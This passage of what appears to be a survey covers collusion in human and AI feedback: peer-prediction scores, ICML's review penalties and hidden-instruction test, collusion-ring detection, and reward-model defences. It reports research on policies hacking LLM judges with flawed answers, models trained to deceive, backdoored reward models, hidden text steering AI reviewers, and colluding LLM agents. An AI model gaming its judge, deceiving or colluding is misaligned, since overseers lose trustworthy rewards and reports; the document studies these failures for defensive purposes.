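Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016), in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, do this with a correlated-agreement score. For a choice between two answers, the score is how often two labelers agree on the same item, minus how often their answers match across different items. In one of their examples, two honest labelers both choose the first option 40% of the time, both choose the second 30% of the time, and disagree otherwise. They agree on 70% of shared items. Each chooses the first option 55% of the time overall, so answers to unrelated items match with probability

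0.55² + 0.45² = 0.505

and the score is 0.70 − 0.505, or 0.195. The table compares this with what two labelers would earn in other ways, assuming that the longer answer comes first half the time:

| How both labelers choose | Agreement on the same item | Agreement across different items | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honestly | 0.70 | 0.505 | 0.195 |
| Always the first answer | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| At random | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
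| Always the longer answer | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The score removes the reward for lazy agreement, but it pays colluders who judge by length more than twice as much as honest labelers, and the colluders save the effort of reading. If honest judgments are unrelated to length, the two groups earn nothing from agreeing with each other, and the colluders earn more on average once they make up more than about 28% of the pool.

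Shnayder and colleagues prove that no way of answering pays more than honesty, but they assume that each person has only one source of information about an item and cares only about payment. They note that the theory doesn't cover, for example, a reviewer who misreports a restaurant's quality to bring it more business. It also doesn't cover a labeler who wants to change how a model treats a company.

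The problem with length extends beyond this score. Gao and colleagues consider all rules that rely only on participants' reports and need no prior knowledge of how honest reports are distributed. They prove that for every such rule, there are situations in which everyone does better by reporting something easy to observe, because the rule can't distinguish between the kinds of information it rewards.

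They then looked at combining peer prediction with trusted checks. For every peer-prediction rule they knew of, the combination needed at least as many checks as a scheme that used checks alone and paid a flat rate otherwise. This is because the checks in the combined scheme have to outweigh the reward for going along with a group that has stopped trying. Under a flat rate, a labeler's pay doesn't depend on what the others do, so labelers gain nothing by coordinating.

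Experiments with people have had mixed results. Gao and colleagues cite three studies in which participants mostly told the truth and one in which they coordinated on uninformative answers. In that last study, a simple online game from 2014, people gave fewer truthful reports under peer prediction than when they had no incentive to be truthful, according to the review *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024). Telling the truth took no effort in that game, so it is a poor guide to tedious work, where people might not bother without an incentive. *Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction* (2021) tested standard methods on peer grading and found that their scores were mostly poor measures of how good each person's reports were.

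### Peer prediction with language models

Labelers who secretly ask a chatbot for answers will agree with each other much as the length colluders do. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) adapts the correlated-agreement score to this problem. The developer has its own language model answer the items, groups the items by the model's answer, and calculates the score within each group. Within a group, the answers of labelers who copy the model match about as often on different items as on the same item, so their score falls towards zero.

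In a test on 10,461 comparisons of chatbot answers, some of the labelers were replaced with simulated cheats who copied GPT-4, answered at random or nearly always gave the most common label. The usual score ranked an honest labeler above a cheat 70% of the time, and the adapted score did so 85% of the time. In the worst tenth of trials, the usual score ranked the honest labeler higher at most 43% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

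The same method would work against colluders who choose answers by length. Among comparisons where the first answer is longer, they always choose the first, so they get no credit for agreeing. But the developer has to guess which feature they are using. The adapted score is also less reliable against people who form an honest opinion and then blend it with the chatbot's answer. Even two sets of answers from the same model stayed somewhat correlated after the researchers accounted for a third set.

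Peer prediction can also train language models directly. In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026), several models answer a question, and a small "expert" model estimates how likely each answer is. A model earns a reward if seeing its answer helps the expert predict another model's answer. For example, if seeing one model's answer raises the expert's estimate for another's from 10% to 40%, the reward is the natural logarithm of 4, or about 1.39.

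The researchers first trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. Further training with peer prediction recovered most of the loss, although the expert model had only 135 million parameters. Peer prediction also did better than training on the verdicts of a 7-billion-parameter LLM judge.

The proofs for peer prediction cover only a model that deceives alone, but a small test included more deceivers. When one of four models was deceptive, it scored below the honest ones. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive models scored higher than honest ones once at least two of the four were deceptive. With a much smaller expert, honest models still scored higher when there were two deceivers, but results were mixed with three. The scores correlated with accuracy at 0.80 in mathematics but only 0.02 in the humanities. Peer prediction may therefore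 be weakest on questions of judgment, where developers most need an alternative to known answers.

Robertson and Koyejo (2025), in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, ask an LLM whether two responses come from the same source, such as the same document, instead of which response is better. The score is the share of matching pairs the LLM recognises plus the share of mismatched pairs it recognises, minus 1. Under several kinds of manipulation, this method separated faithful from problematic responses 70–77% of the time, while ordinary LLM judges were closer to chance. Distorting a response can't increase the information it shares with honest responses. But they acknowledge that this guarantee can fail if models add the same useless material to their responses, which is another version of the length problem.

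### Charging for influence and rewarding accuracy

A different payment rule discourages people from exaggerating how strong their preferences are. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (2024) proposes charging each labeler for the harm their report does to the others. *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (2024) uses a similar rule, borrowed from auctions, for groups that each submit a reward model.

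Suppose formal answers are worth $5 to Ana, while informal ones are worth $4 to Ben and Carla together. Formal answers win, and Ana pays the $4 that the others lose. If formal answers were worth only $3 to Ana, she could still win by claiming $5, but she would pay $4 for something worth $3 to her. Both papers prove that each participant does best by reporting honestly, whatever the others report.

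Two people can still beat the rule by exaggerating together. Suppose formality is worth $1 to Ana and $1 to Dev, but each claims it is worth $10. Formal answers win $20 to $4. They would have won $10 to $4 without Ana's report, so it harms nobody and she pays nothing. The same is true of Dev. Kleine Buening and colleagues also consider such payments impractical in many real applications.

Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, use influence as the reward instead of money. In each round, labelers state the probability that one answer is better than another. The developer later learns from customers which answer really was better, scoring the outcome as 1 or 0, and updates each labeler's weight:

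new weight = old weight × (1 − α × average squared error)

With 100 labelers and 100 rounds, the formula sets α at about 0.2. If the first answer turns out better, a labeler who gave it a 90% chance has a squared error of 0.01 and keeps 99.8% of their weight. One who gave it a 10% chance has an error of 0.81 and keeps 83.8%. After ten such rounds, the accurate labeler has 98% of their original weight and the other has 17%. Exaggerating confidence raises a labeler's expected error. Someone who believes the chance is 70% expects an error of 0.21 if they report 70% and 0.30 if they report 100%.

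Hao and Duan prove that the average gap between this method and the single best labeler shrinks to zero over time, which need not happen with a plain average or a median. They also argue that a median encourages lying when labelers want the system to use their own report. Kleine Buening and colleagues' case for medians in strategyproof RLHF assumes instead that labelers care about how the final policy behaves, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

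A colluder who cares about the policy could report accurately for months so that their reports carry more weight, then use that weight on one topic. The method also needs a later verdict that colluders can't influence, and customer feedback may not qualify, since organised users can distort that too. Hao and Duan tested the method only with randomly generated labelers and outcomes.

### When one offence sinks every paper

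Conferences rarely pay reviewers, but many reviewers also submit papers, which a conference can reject as a penalty. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* allows the conference to reject all of an author's submissions without review for offences that include collusion and trying to identify reviewers. The same penalty applies to hiding text in a paper to manipulate an AI reviewer, even if some of the authors didn't know about it. ICML also records offenders' names and may share them with other conferences and journals.

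Such a rule is appealing because it meets the deterrence condition at a lower chance of detection. Suppose an author has eight papers, each with a 25% chance of acceptance, and collusion would raise one paper's chance to 75%. The author gains 0.5 expected acceptances by colluding. If the conference rejects only the offending paper, an author who is caught loses 0.75 expected acceptances, so the chance of getting caught must exceed 67% to deter collusion. If it rejects all eight, the author loses 2.5, and any chance above 20% is enough. The broader penalty adds no deterrence for an author with only one paper.

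The rule can also punish people who did nothing wrong. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues warn in *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review* that one offending paper may lead to the rejection of every paper by any of its authors. If a student hides text in a paper and their supervisor has ten other papers, each with three more students, up to 30 uninvolved students could lose a paper. The organisers urge group leaders to be vigilant. Supervisors may be able to prevent some offences, and without such a rule a group could let a junior member take the blame. But a student has little power to check a supervisor's conduct, let alone that of the supervisor's other coauthors.

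Such a severe penalty may also make offences harder to discover. Witnesses have exposed several known cases of collusion, but under this rule, a coauthor who reports an offence could lose all their own papers. The penalty would then raise L but lower p. Protecting the papers of coauthors who report offences would reduce this problem.

ICML used a narrower penalty in March 2026. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that 506 reviewers used language models after agreeing not to. Each paper needed a named author who would review for the conference, and ICML rejected 497 papers because that person had broken the agreement. The rejections also affected their co-authors. Of the 506 reviewers, 108 were not the named reviewer for any active paper, so their violations caused no rejections.

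People checked every case, and the organisers put the chance of even one false accusation at 0.0001. Evidence of collusion is seldom that strong. If a test for collusion wrongly flags one honest author in a thousand, a conference with 10,000 honest authors would punish ten of them, along with their coauthors.

### Paid labelers, users and AI judges

Audits also suit paid labelers, who have wages and future work to lose. But their losses are limited, because they can quit, and someone with a second account may lose little if the first is closed. A vendor has more to lose. A 5% chance of losing a $500,000 contract has an expected cost of $25,000, which gives the vendor a reason to monitor its workers. As with coauthors, the penalty would also hurt honest workers, and it might tempt the vendor to hide any fraud it finds.

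Users who rate answers for free have no wages to lose, so the developer can do little more than ignore their votes or give them less weight. *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes setting these weights with a hidden test, in which users compare answers from two models and the developer knows which model is better. Users who tend to prefer the better model's answers get more weight. This should filter out careless users, but a coalition could vote honestly on most prompts and lie only on its chosen topic.

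An LLM judge has no use for money, though it may respond to a fine described in its task. In *Breaking the Secret* (2026), language-model agents could lose a deposit if they colluded. They always colluded when there was no deposit, and colluded less often as the deposit grew. At one deposit level, a GPT model colluded 67% of the time when agents could not earn a reward for reporting collusion, and 53% of the time when they could.

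A more direct method is to lower the judge's reward during training when it fails an audit. Suppose a biased verdict earns one point more than a fair one, perhaps because other judges share the bias. If the developer audits 1% of verdicts, the penalty for failing an audit must exceed 100 points. Rare, very large penalties can make training unstable, so it is better to audit more often, which takes little effort wherever a program can check the answer. Rewarding judges for agreeing with one another is riskier, since copies of one model share biases even without coordinating. A developer that rents its judge from another company may be unable to train it, and can then only stop using it.

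## Checking identities and detecting groups that act together

Every limit on a coalition's share of the labels depends on counting people correctly. Suppose 10 of 1,000 labelers collude, and a developer draws three labelers at random for each item. The colluders hold a majority on about 0.03% of items. If each colluder secretly runs 10 accounts, they control 100 of 1,090 accounts and hold a majority on about 2.4% of items, roughly 80 times as many. Random assignment can't correct for this unless the developer can tell that the 100 accounts belong to 10 people.

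### Fake reviewers with verified email addresses

Shah, Bok and colleagues (2025), in *Identity Theft in AI Conference Peer Review*, report that OpenReview's staff found 94 reviewer profiles with fake identities while investigating several AI conferences in early 2024 and April 2025. A dishonest researcher would sign up under another researcher's name, with that person's affiliation and publications but a different email address. The impostor then tried to get assigned to their own papers and review them favourably. Some people created several fake profiles to improve their chances.

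In all 94 cases, someone had confirmed the profile's email address by clicking a link, which proved only that they controlled the address. Ninety-two of the addresses belonged to reputable universities, and two used the domains of institutions that no longer exist. Universities commonly let members and visitors create extra addresses, and many impostors had used one that resembled a real person's name.

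Requiring a university address would therefore not have stopped most of these impostors, and a surprising number of legitimate reviewers don't have one. ORCID, which gives researchers a permanent identifier, doesn't verify who they are or prevent duplicates. Many conferences also import reviewer lists from previous years, so an undetected impostor can keep getting invitations.

Shah and colleagues propose several checks, some of which OpenReview has already introduced. Most have a rough equivalent for paid labelers:

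| Check on reviewers | What it could reveal | Possible equivalent for labelers |
|---|---|---|
| Match the reviewer's account to the one that submitted their earlier papers | Someone who has copied a publication list | Match the account to a long record of audited work |
| Have an established researcher vouch for a newcomer, with consequences for abuse | An invented person | Make the vendor answer for each worker |
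| Look closely at profiles created just before a deadline | Accounts opened for one purpose | Look closely at accounts opened just before a project |
| Compare IP addresses and browser details | Several accounts on one computer | The same check |
| Search regularly for duplicate profiles | One person with several accounts | Compare identity documents and payment details |

A labeling vendor can check identities more easily than a conference can, because it pays its workers and can ask them for documents. But people buy and sell labeling accounts, which weakens any check done only at sign-up, since the person who passes it may not be the person who does the work. Users who rate answers for free are harder to check, and many would probably stop voting if a developer asked for identification.

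Someone can also use their real name but misrepresent their expertise. Hsieh, Raghunathan and Shah found in *Vulnerability of Automated Text Matching–Based Reviewer Assignments to Collusions* that a colluding author and reviewer could distort the text match between a submission and the reviewer's past papers. This moved 67% of reviewers who started at rank 1,001 for a paper into the top five.

Two changes made text matching more robust. When reviewers had to list ten past papers, only 19% reached the top five. In another test, averaging over all the papers a reviewer listed, instead of using the best match, reduced the share who reached the top five from 49% to 32%. But averaging may penalise people who work in several fields, and many new researchers don't have ten papers. Conferences can't rely on human readers instead, because readers in a randomised trial complained more about manipulated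 abstracts but had similar complaints about honest ones.

### Searching for unusually dense groups

A ring whose members use their real names can pass every identity check, so organisers also have to look at how reviewers behave. One approach is to draw a graph of the bids, with a dot for each reviewer and an arrow from Ana to Ben if Ana bid on at least one of Ben's papers. Ten people can have up to 90 arrows among them, because each can point to nine others. A group's density is the share of its possible arrows that exist. Dense-subgraph algorithms search for groups with an unusually high density for their size.

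Jecmen, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *On the Detection of Reviewer-Author Collusion Rings From Paper Bidding*, tested whether such algorithms can find rings from bids and authorship alone. One dataset contained real bids from AAMAS 2021, an AI conference, with 526 papers and 596 reviewers. The other had 2,446 real computer science papers, 2,483 reviewers, and artificial bids designed to match statistics from NeurIPS 2016. The researchers assumed that all the original bids were honest, then created rings by choosing authors at random and adding bids among them. They repeated this 50 times for each combination of ring size and density.

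Honest reviewers also formed dense groups. The AAMAS data contained 13 groups of six in which each member had bid on a paper by every other member, and the artificial data contained six such groups of nine. An organiser who treated these groups as rings might accuse specialists who simply want to read one another's work.

The algorithms mostly missed a ring of ten, even though it should have stood out because neither dataset had an honest group of that size with every possible arrow. Jecmen and colleagues measured overlap, the number of people both in the ring and on the algorithm's list divided by the number in either. If an algorithm names ten people and five belong to a ring of ten, the overlap is 5/15, or 33%.

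For ten colluders who bid on all of one another's papers, the best average overlap was 31%, from an algorithm the researchers had adapted for the task. That result was on the AAMAS data, and the same algorithm scored about zero on the other dataset. The other algorithms in their main results averaged 3% or less on rings of ten.

Larger rings were much easier to find. TellTail, an algorithm that has found fake followers on Twitter, had an overlap of only 2–3% with fully connected rings of ten, but 96% with rings of 16. But in the AAMAS data, the overlap for rings of 16 fell to 2% when a fifth of the arrows were missing.

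Rings could also succeed without being dense enough to detect. Undetected colluders got another member assigned to review up to 30% of the ring's papers in the AAMAS data and 24% in the artificial data. Of these colluders, 54% in the AAMAS data and 35% in the artificial data had at least one paper reviewed by another member.

These experiments didn't use text similarity, past coauthorship or the strength of each bid, any of which might improve detection. The researchers also had to guess who wrote each AAMAS paper, because the public data didn't include authors. Real conference data could give different results, but bids and authorship alone look like a poor basis for accusing anyone.

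### Colluders who share a field

Members of real collusion rings probably work on related subjects, since reviewers are less likely to be assigned papers outside their expertise. In their simulated conference, Zhou and colleagues formed rings from authors who were already good matches for one another's papers. With 18 colluders among 140 reviewers, one algorithm flagged 89 people, including 16 of the colluders. Only 18% of those flagged were colluding, not much more than the 13% among all reviewers. When it used only the strongest bids, the TellTail algorithm flagged about four people, three of them colluders, and missed the other 15.

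In *A Dataset on Malicious Paper Bidding in Peer Review*, Jecmen, Yoon and colleagues (2022) studied how people bid when they try to collude. Students on a graduate AI course first bid honestly on 28 invented papers. The researchers then put most of them in groups of two to four, asked them to get assigned to one another's papers, and warned them that the organisers were looking for suspicious bids. The researchers received 35 honest responses and 31 malicious ones. The 20 students who used the two most common strategies always got at least one of their target papers.

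The researchers tried three simple ways to rank reviewers from most to least suspicious. Counting how many more negative than positive bids each reviewer made worked best, and placed the average colluder about a quarter of the way down the list. Looking for bids that didn't fit the overall pattern did no better than chance. Neither did looking for pairs who had bid on each other's papers, because with so few papers, honest pairs often did this by accident.

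Pair detection worked extremely well on a dataset enlarged to 5,000 reviewers and papers, except against groups of three or four who bid in a circle. But honest reviewers in that dataset bid at random within their subjects, so few of them would have bid on each other's papers. In the real AAMAS bids, the 2024 study found 1,113 honest pairs who had bid on each other's papers, among 398 authors, so pair detection would probably raise many more false alarms at a real conference.

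### Evidence from the reviews

Organisers have more evidence once the reviews are in. Rabinovitz, Gonen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Collusion in Peer Review*, remove a suspected group's reviews and recalculate the results. They measure how many of the group's papers would no longer be accepted and how much other papers' scores would rise. They also measure how strongly reviewers disagree about the group's papers. They consider a group suspicious if these measurements are extreme compared with those of random groups of the same size.

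There are too many possible groups to check them all, so the search starts with clusters of reviewers who have similar research interests and affiliations, then adds or removes one person at a time. Rabinovitz and colleagues tested this search on data from ICLR 2021, which had 2,594 submissions, after adding rings whose members gave one another high scores and everyone else low ones.

The search's broad list included about 80% of the ring, but only about 55% of the people on it were colluding. For larger rings, over 90% of the people on a stricter list were colluding, but it included only about 20% of the rings' members.

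Small rings would be much harder to identify. The broad list included about 150 people even when the ring was small, so for a ring of ten, at least 140 of the people listed would have been innocent. The stricter list was statistically significant in every trial only once the ring had about 120 members. The public data hid the reviewers' names, so the researchers assigned reviews to people at random. This removed any honest tendency of specialists to like work similar to their own, a tendency that could cause false alarms at a real conference. The method also needs an honest majority, because otherwise the colluders' scores become the norm.

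Stelmakh, Shah and Singh (2020), in *Catch Me if I Can*, look for people who manipulate reviews to help themselves when reviewers rank one another's work instead of scoring it. A dishonest reviewer who gives scores can mark everything down, which shows in the average score they give. One who ranks can't do this because something has to come first, and the most useful lie depends on how good the reviewer's own work is.

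The test measures how much each reviewer's ranking helps their own work, compared with other people's work that they didn't review. If reviews were assigned at random and everyone ranked honestly, reviewers' own work should gain no more on average than that other work. The test combines the evidence from all reviewers, so it can detect strategic ranking without identifying who did it.

Stelmakh and colleagues prove a limit on their test's false alarms, and report strong detection power in an experiment that gave people a reason to rank strategically. The proof assumes that people's honest tastes are unrelated to the work they produce. The test isn't designed to catch two colluders who praise each other, since neither person's ranking needs to help their own work.

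### A test with a known error rate

Some ICML 2026 reviewers had agreed not to use language models, and the organisers had a much more certain way to detect violations of this rule. According to Agarwal and colleagues, the organisers hid an instruction in the PDF of every submission that a model would read but a person would not normally see. It told the model to include two phrases in the review. The organisers drew the phrases at random for each paper from a list of 170,000, so the chance of drawing any particular pair was less than one in ten billion.

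The test caught 795 reviews by 506 reviewers, about 1% of all reviews. Each case was checked by hand, partly to make sure the reviewer wasn't just pointing out the hidden text. Because the phrases were chosen at random, the organisers could calculate the probability of a false accusation without knowing how honest reviewers usually write.

The test probably missed many violations. In trials before the submission deadline, most models followed the instruction more than 80% of the time. But reviewers could edit the phrases out, and the method was publicly known for almost the whole review period. The organisers thought it might catch only the most careless reviewers, who had copied a model's output straight into their review.

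Organisers can't use bids to calculate an error rate for collusion in a similar way, because they don't control which honest specialists bid on one another's papers. ICML's test doesn't detect collusion either, since a reviewer can use a language model without having any deal with an author, and colluders can write their own reviews.

A developer could hide instructions in tasks to find labelers who paste their work into a chatbot. This would work best for written explanations, which have room for unusual phrases. A choice between two answers gives much less evidence, because if the hidden instruction is to choose one of two equally good answers, an honest labeler will choose it half the time. With 20 such items, the chance of an honest labeler matching every instruction by accident falls to about one in a million.

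### False alarms in a large pool

Even a fairly accurate test can flag more honest people than colluders if colluders are rare. Suppose 1% of 20,000 labelers collude, and a test flags 90% of the colluders and 2% of the honest labelers. It would flag 180 colluders and 396 honest labelers.

| | Colluding | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 180 | 396 | 576 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 19,404 | 19,424 |
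| Total | 200 | 19,800 | 20,000 |

Only 31% of the flagged labelers are colluding, so dismissing all 576 would punish more than two honest people for every colluder. For 90% of the flagged labelers to be colluding, the test could flag at most 20 honest people, or about 0.1% of all honest labelers.

A second test with the same error rates would leave 162 colluders and about eight honest people flagged if the two tests' mistakes were unrelated, but they often are related. Honest labelers with similar backgrounds may agree unusually often and also work in the same office, so a test based on votes and one based on internet connections could both flag them.

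A developer needs less evidence to set labels aside than to punish a labeler. If everyone does the same amount of work, ignoring the 576 flagged labelers would discard 2% of the honest labels and cut the colluders' share of all labels from 1% to about 0.1%. But if many of the 396 honest labelers among those flagged belong to one minority, the reward model would learn less about that minority's views.

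The developer can reduce this risk by having trusted people recheck some of the flagged labels first. Rechecking 20 labels per person would take 11,520 checks. At $1 to $10 each, that would cost about $12,000 to $115,000.

### Do labelers leave clearer traces?

The large number of judgments per labeler should make groups easier to find, but it helps less when colluders coordinate on only a few items. Suppose two honest labelers agree on 70% of items. If they share 200 items, they will agree on about 140, usually give or take six or seven. Two colluders who always vote together will agree on all 200. But if they coordinate on only 20 items and vote honestly on the rest, they will agree on about 146, which is within the normal range for honest labelers.

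A pool of 20,000 labelers contains about 200 million pairs. A test that wrongly flagged one honest pair in a million would still flag about 200 honest pairs.

Random assignment makes this kind of detection harder. If each person labels 500 items and each item gets three labels, the average pair of people shares only 0.05 items. Giving everyone some of the same items would help only until colluders compared their items and found the shared ones, as with shared test questions.

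Checking one topic at a time is more promising. Suppose all 20,000 people label five comparisons involving one company. Honest labelers choose the answer that favours the company 30% of the time, while the 200 colluders always choose it. About 0.24% of honest labelers, or 48 people, would choose it all five times by chance. The developer would find about 248 people who did so instead of the expected 48. The developer couldn't tell which ones were colluding, but would have a reason to collect new labels on that topic.

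This calculation assumes that honest labelers judge each comparison independently. Some people may sincerely like the company and favour it every time, so their votes would look the same as the colluders'. Timing and account links could help tell the two groups apart, because accounts that opened on the same day, use the same device and favour the same company deserve more suspicion than accounts that only vote alike.

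Experience with online fraud applies to some of these attacks better than to others. Jecmen and colleagues (2024) note that fraud on online platforms often involves large numbers of fake accounts, while colluding reviewers may more often use their real identities. Someone who votes on a leaderboard from hundreds of accounts is more like the online fraudsters and may leave many links between accounts, whereas a few paid labelers with one account each are more like the colluding reviewers.

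Labelers and leaderboard voters can also hide more easily than reviewers. A reviewer who bids on extra papers to look normal may be assigned those papers instead of a friend's, while a voter can cast any number of honest votes and still cast a dishonest one. Fraudar, an algorithm for finding fake product reviews, counters this with a suspicion score that doesn't fall when an account also reviews honest products. But it was one of the algorithms that missed the ring of ten, so success against fake product reviews is weak evidence that it would find a small group of labelers.

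### Inspecting a reward model's features

A developer can also look for the effects of false labels inside the reward model. The model's internal numbers are hard to interpret because each one can contribute to many concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a second neural network that converts these numbers into a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Some features correspond to a recognisable concept, such as a refusal to help with a harmful request.

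Shi and colleagues used these features to clean preference data about safety. They trained small reward models on about 102,000 pairs of answers and extracted 16,384 features. GPT-4o then rated how relevant the most promising features were to safety, and the researchers kept 32 of them. On a separate sample of 500 features, GPT-4o and human raters gave identical scores more than 80% of the time.

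Shi and colleagues scored each pair of answers by how much more the preferred answer activated features linked to safe behaviour, and how much less it activated those linked to unsafe behaviour. They then removed the lowest-scoring pairs and trained new reward models on the rest, which improved the models' performance on safety tests.

A low score means that a label conflicts with what the model has learned about safety, so this method might expose a small number of false labels. However, the researchers used it to remove poor labels already in the data and did not test it on a coalition's labels. Like other filters that rely on a model's own predictions, it could also discard honest labels on a topic where a coalition supplied most of the labels.

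Sparse features can also help detect inputs that make a reward model reverse a correct preference. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) included experiments on a model with a backdoor, trained on data with 10% poisoned examples. The researchers trained a classifier to distinguish ordinary pairs of answers from pairs in which a planted cue reversed the preference. On one safety dataset, the classifier was right 92.7% of the time using sparse features, but only 54.3% using the model's raw internal numbers. Across all models, datasets and types of altered input, accuracy with sparse features was above 90% in 15 of 18 tests, and the lowest result was 78.6%.

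The researchers also repaired much of the damage without retraining the reward model. Suppressing the features that the cue activated most strongly restored the correct preference in 95.1% of affected pairs from the same dataset. The model still correctly ranked 95.6% of the ordinary test pairs, all of which it had ranked correctly before the change.

These results depend on having examples of the altered inputs. The main experiments used a separate classifier for each type of alteration, and a developer who doesn't know what an attacker planted may have no examples to train one on. The classifiers flag inputs but don't identify the false labels that created the backdoor or the people who supplied them. A coalition that favours one company may be harder to detect this way, because its labels can change the model's preference on the whole topic without any special cue.

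## Making a single LLM judge harder to game

A policy in training can produce the same effect as colluding labelers without having to find partners, agree on a plan or keep it secret. All its answers come from one network, so when a judge rewards a flawed answer to one prompt, the update makes similar flaws more likely in answers to other prompts. The judge may soon be scoring thousands of answers with the same flaw.

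*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models an LLM judge's score as

score = true quality + bias + noise

and defines gaming as a rise in the average bias during training. Suppose the average score climbs by 1.5 points while true quality improves by 0.2. The noise averages out, so bias accounts for the other 1.3 points. A developer usually sees only the total.

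Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained policies with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on school mathematics problems, where answers are easy to check. The judges that rewarded them saw the problem and the solution but not the correct answer. On a separate set of problems, one judge accepted 57% of the smaller policy's answers before training and 91% after 150 steps, while the share of correct answers fell from 33% to 25%. Another judge came to accept nearly all of that policy's answers, while accuracy fell to 2%. When Wang rewarded correct answers instead, the larger policy's accuracy rose by about five points, so it could have learned from a better reward. The smaller policy showed no clear gain.

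Some of the wrong answers that judges accepted looked like honest work. In one, every step was right except the last, which added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31. Stronger judges were harder to fool, but late in training even the best one accepted about half of all wrong answers.

Conference rules for assigning reviewers don't help here, because they control only who reads a paper. They can stop a dishonest reviewer from getting a particular paper, but they can't stop a paper from fooling an honest reviewer, for instance through hidden text that the reviewer's AI assistant follows. Assigning a different reviewer helps only if that reviewer doesn't have the same weakness.

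### Which weakness a policy finds first

A judge may have many weaknesses, but a policy can learn to exploit one only if it sometimes produces the right kind of answer. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, combine the two conditions in a measure called exposure:

exposure = N × p × f

A flawed pattern earns an average of N × p × f rewards per training step, where N is the number of answers per step, p is the share of answers that follow the pattern, and f is the share of those that the judge accepts. With 256 answers per step, a pattern that appears in 4% of answers and fools the judge half the time earns about five rewards per step. A pattern that fools the judge 90% of the time but appears in only 0.3% of answers earns about 0.7.

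Lyu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on mathematics problems against seven judges. The flawed patterns hardly ever appeared naturally, so in most runs the researchers first taught the policy to produce 14 of them at varying rates. The policy went on to exploit the judge in 12 of 36 runs. The pattern with the highest exposure came first in all 12, while the pattern that fooled the judge most often came first in only six.

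A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers was a poor guide to how well it resisted gaming. Of two related judges, one scored 98% and the other 93%. On hard problems, the policy exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and the other in only one.

All the exploitation happened on hard problems. The training method compares each answer with others to the same prompt and gives it an advantage, a number that sets how strongly the answer changes the policy. In groups of eight, if the judge accepts a share q of the answers, each accepted answer has an advantage of

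√(7(1 − q) / 8q)

This is about 2.5 if the judge accepts one answer and 0.5 if it accepts six. An undeserved reward therefore has the most influence where honest attempts rarely succeed.

### Eight defences compared

*LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents RobustJudge, a framework for testing judges against attackers who write the text being judged, the same position a conference author is in. The study covers 15 attacks, eight tasks ranging from summarisation to mathematics, and 13 judge models, including GPT-5 and several open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. It compares eight defences, but only on machine translation in six language directions.

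Three of the defences try to detect manipulated text. Two are perplexity filters, which block text to which a language model assigns low probability, either as a whole or in any one passage. The third prompts an LLM to look for manipulation. The other five change what the judge reads. Re-tokenization breaks words into unusual pieces to disrupt text that depends on exact wording. The remaining four put markers around the answer, repeat the judge's instructions after it, add a warning, or separate the instructions from the answer in a structured format.

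| Defence | Attacks that still succeeded | Normal judging preserved | Extra model use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | 27.7% | 43.3% | Two scoring passes |
| Perplexity filter by passage | 21.7% | 40.0% | One pass per passage, plus one |
| LLM detector | 27.3% | 66.7% | One LLM call |
| Re-tokenization | 16.8% | 29.7% | None |
| Markers around the answer | 61.1% | 93.4% | None |
| Repeated instructions | 63.8% | 92.2% | None |
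| Warning | 61.8% | 93.0% | None |
| Structured separation | 59.8% | 84.1% | None |

For the three detectors, "normal judging preserved" is the share of honest answers they let through. For the others, it measures how little the scores of honest answers changed.

Li and colleagues conclude that no defence was best on robustness, usefulness and cost together. About 60% of attacks succeeded without any defence, and markers, repeated instructions and warnings made no clear difference. The LLM detector did best, at 30.3%, on a combined measure that averages the share of successful attacks with the share of usefulness lost, where lower is better. But an undefended judge loses no usefulness, so by the same formula it would get about 29.9% and narrowly beat all eight defences. Whether a detector is worth having depends on how common attacks are.

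False alarms cause a further problem in training. If the detector blocks a third of honest answers and those answers get no reward, the policy learns to avoid whatever triggers the detector, including good ways of writing.

The success rates are also easy to misread, because when a judge scores answers one at a time, RobustJudge counts any undeserved rise in the score as a success. Attacks on GPT-5 succeeded 83% of the time but raised the scores it gave by only about 1.2 points out of ten on average. In training, however, even a small rise can lift an answer above its group's average.

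### Prompts and newer judges

In RobustJudge, the wording of the judge's prompt greatly affected how often attacks succeeded. One attack fooled Mistral-7B 37.5% of the time with a plain prompt and 96.3% of the time with a more detailed, widely used one. The detailed prompt was safer for Llama 3.1 8B, reducing the average success rate of three attacks from 13% to 1.1%. Developers therefore can't choose a safe prompt without testing it on the judge they plan to use.

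Li and colleagues then built a prompt by changing one component at a time and keeping whichever version best resisted one attack on Chinese–English translation. Under the resulting prompt, the judge writes its own answer before comparing the candidates. This cut the average attack success rate against Mistral from 62% under the detailed prompt to 17.5%, and it also worked on other languages and attacks. But on OpenChat, the model they had used to design the prompt, the detailed prompt was still safer.

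Tuning a prompt on a few examples can also give a false sense of progress. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a prompt tuned on 15 cases agreed with human labels on 80% of them, but on only 52% of the full set of 54.

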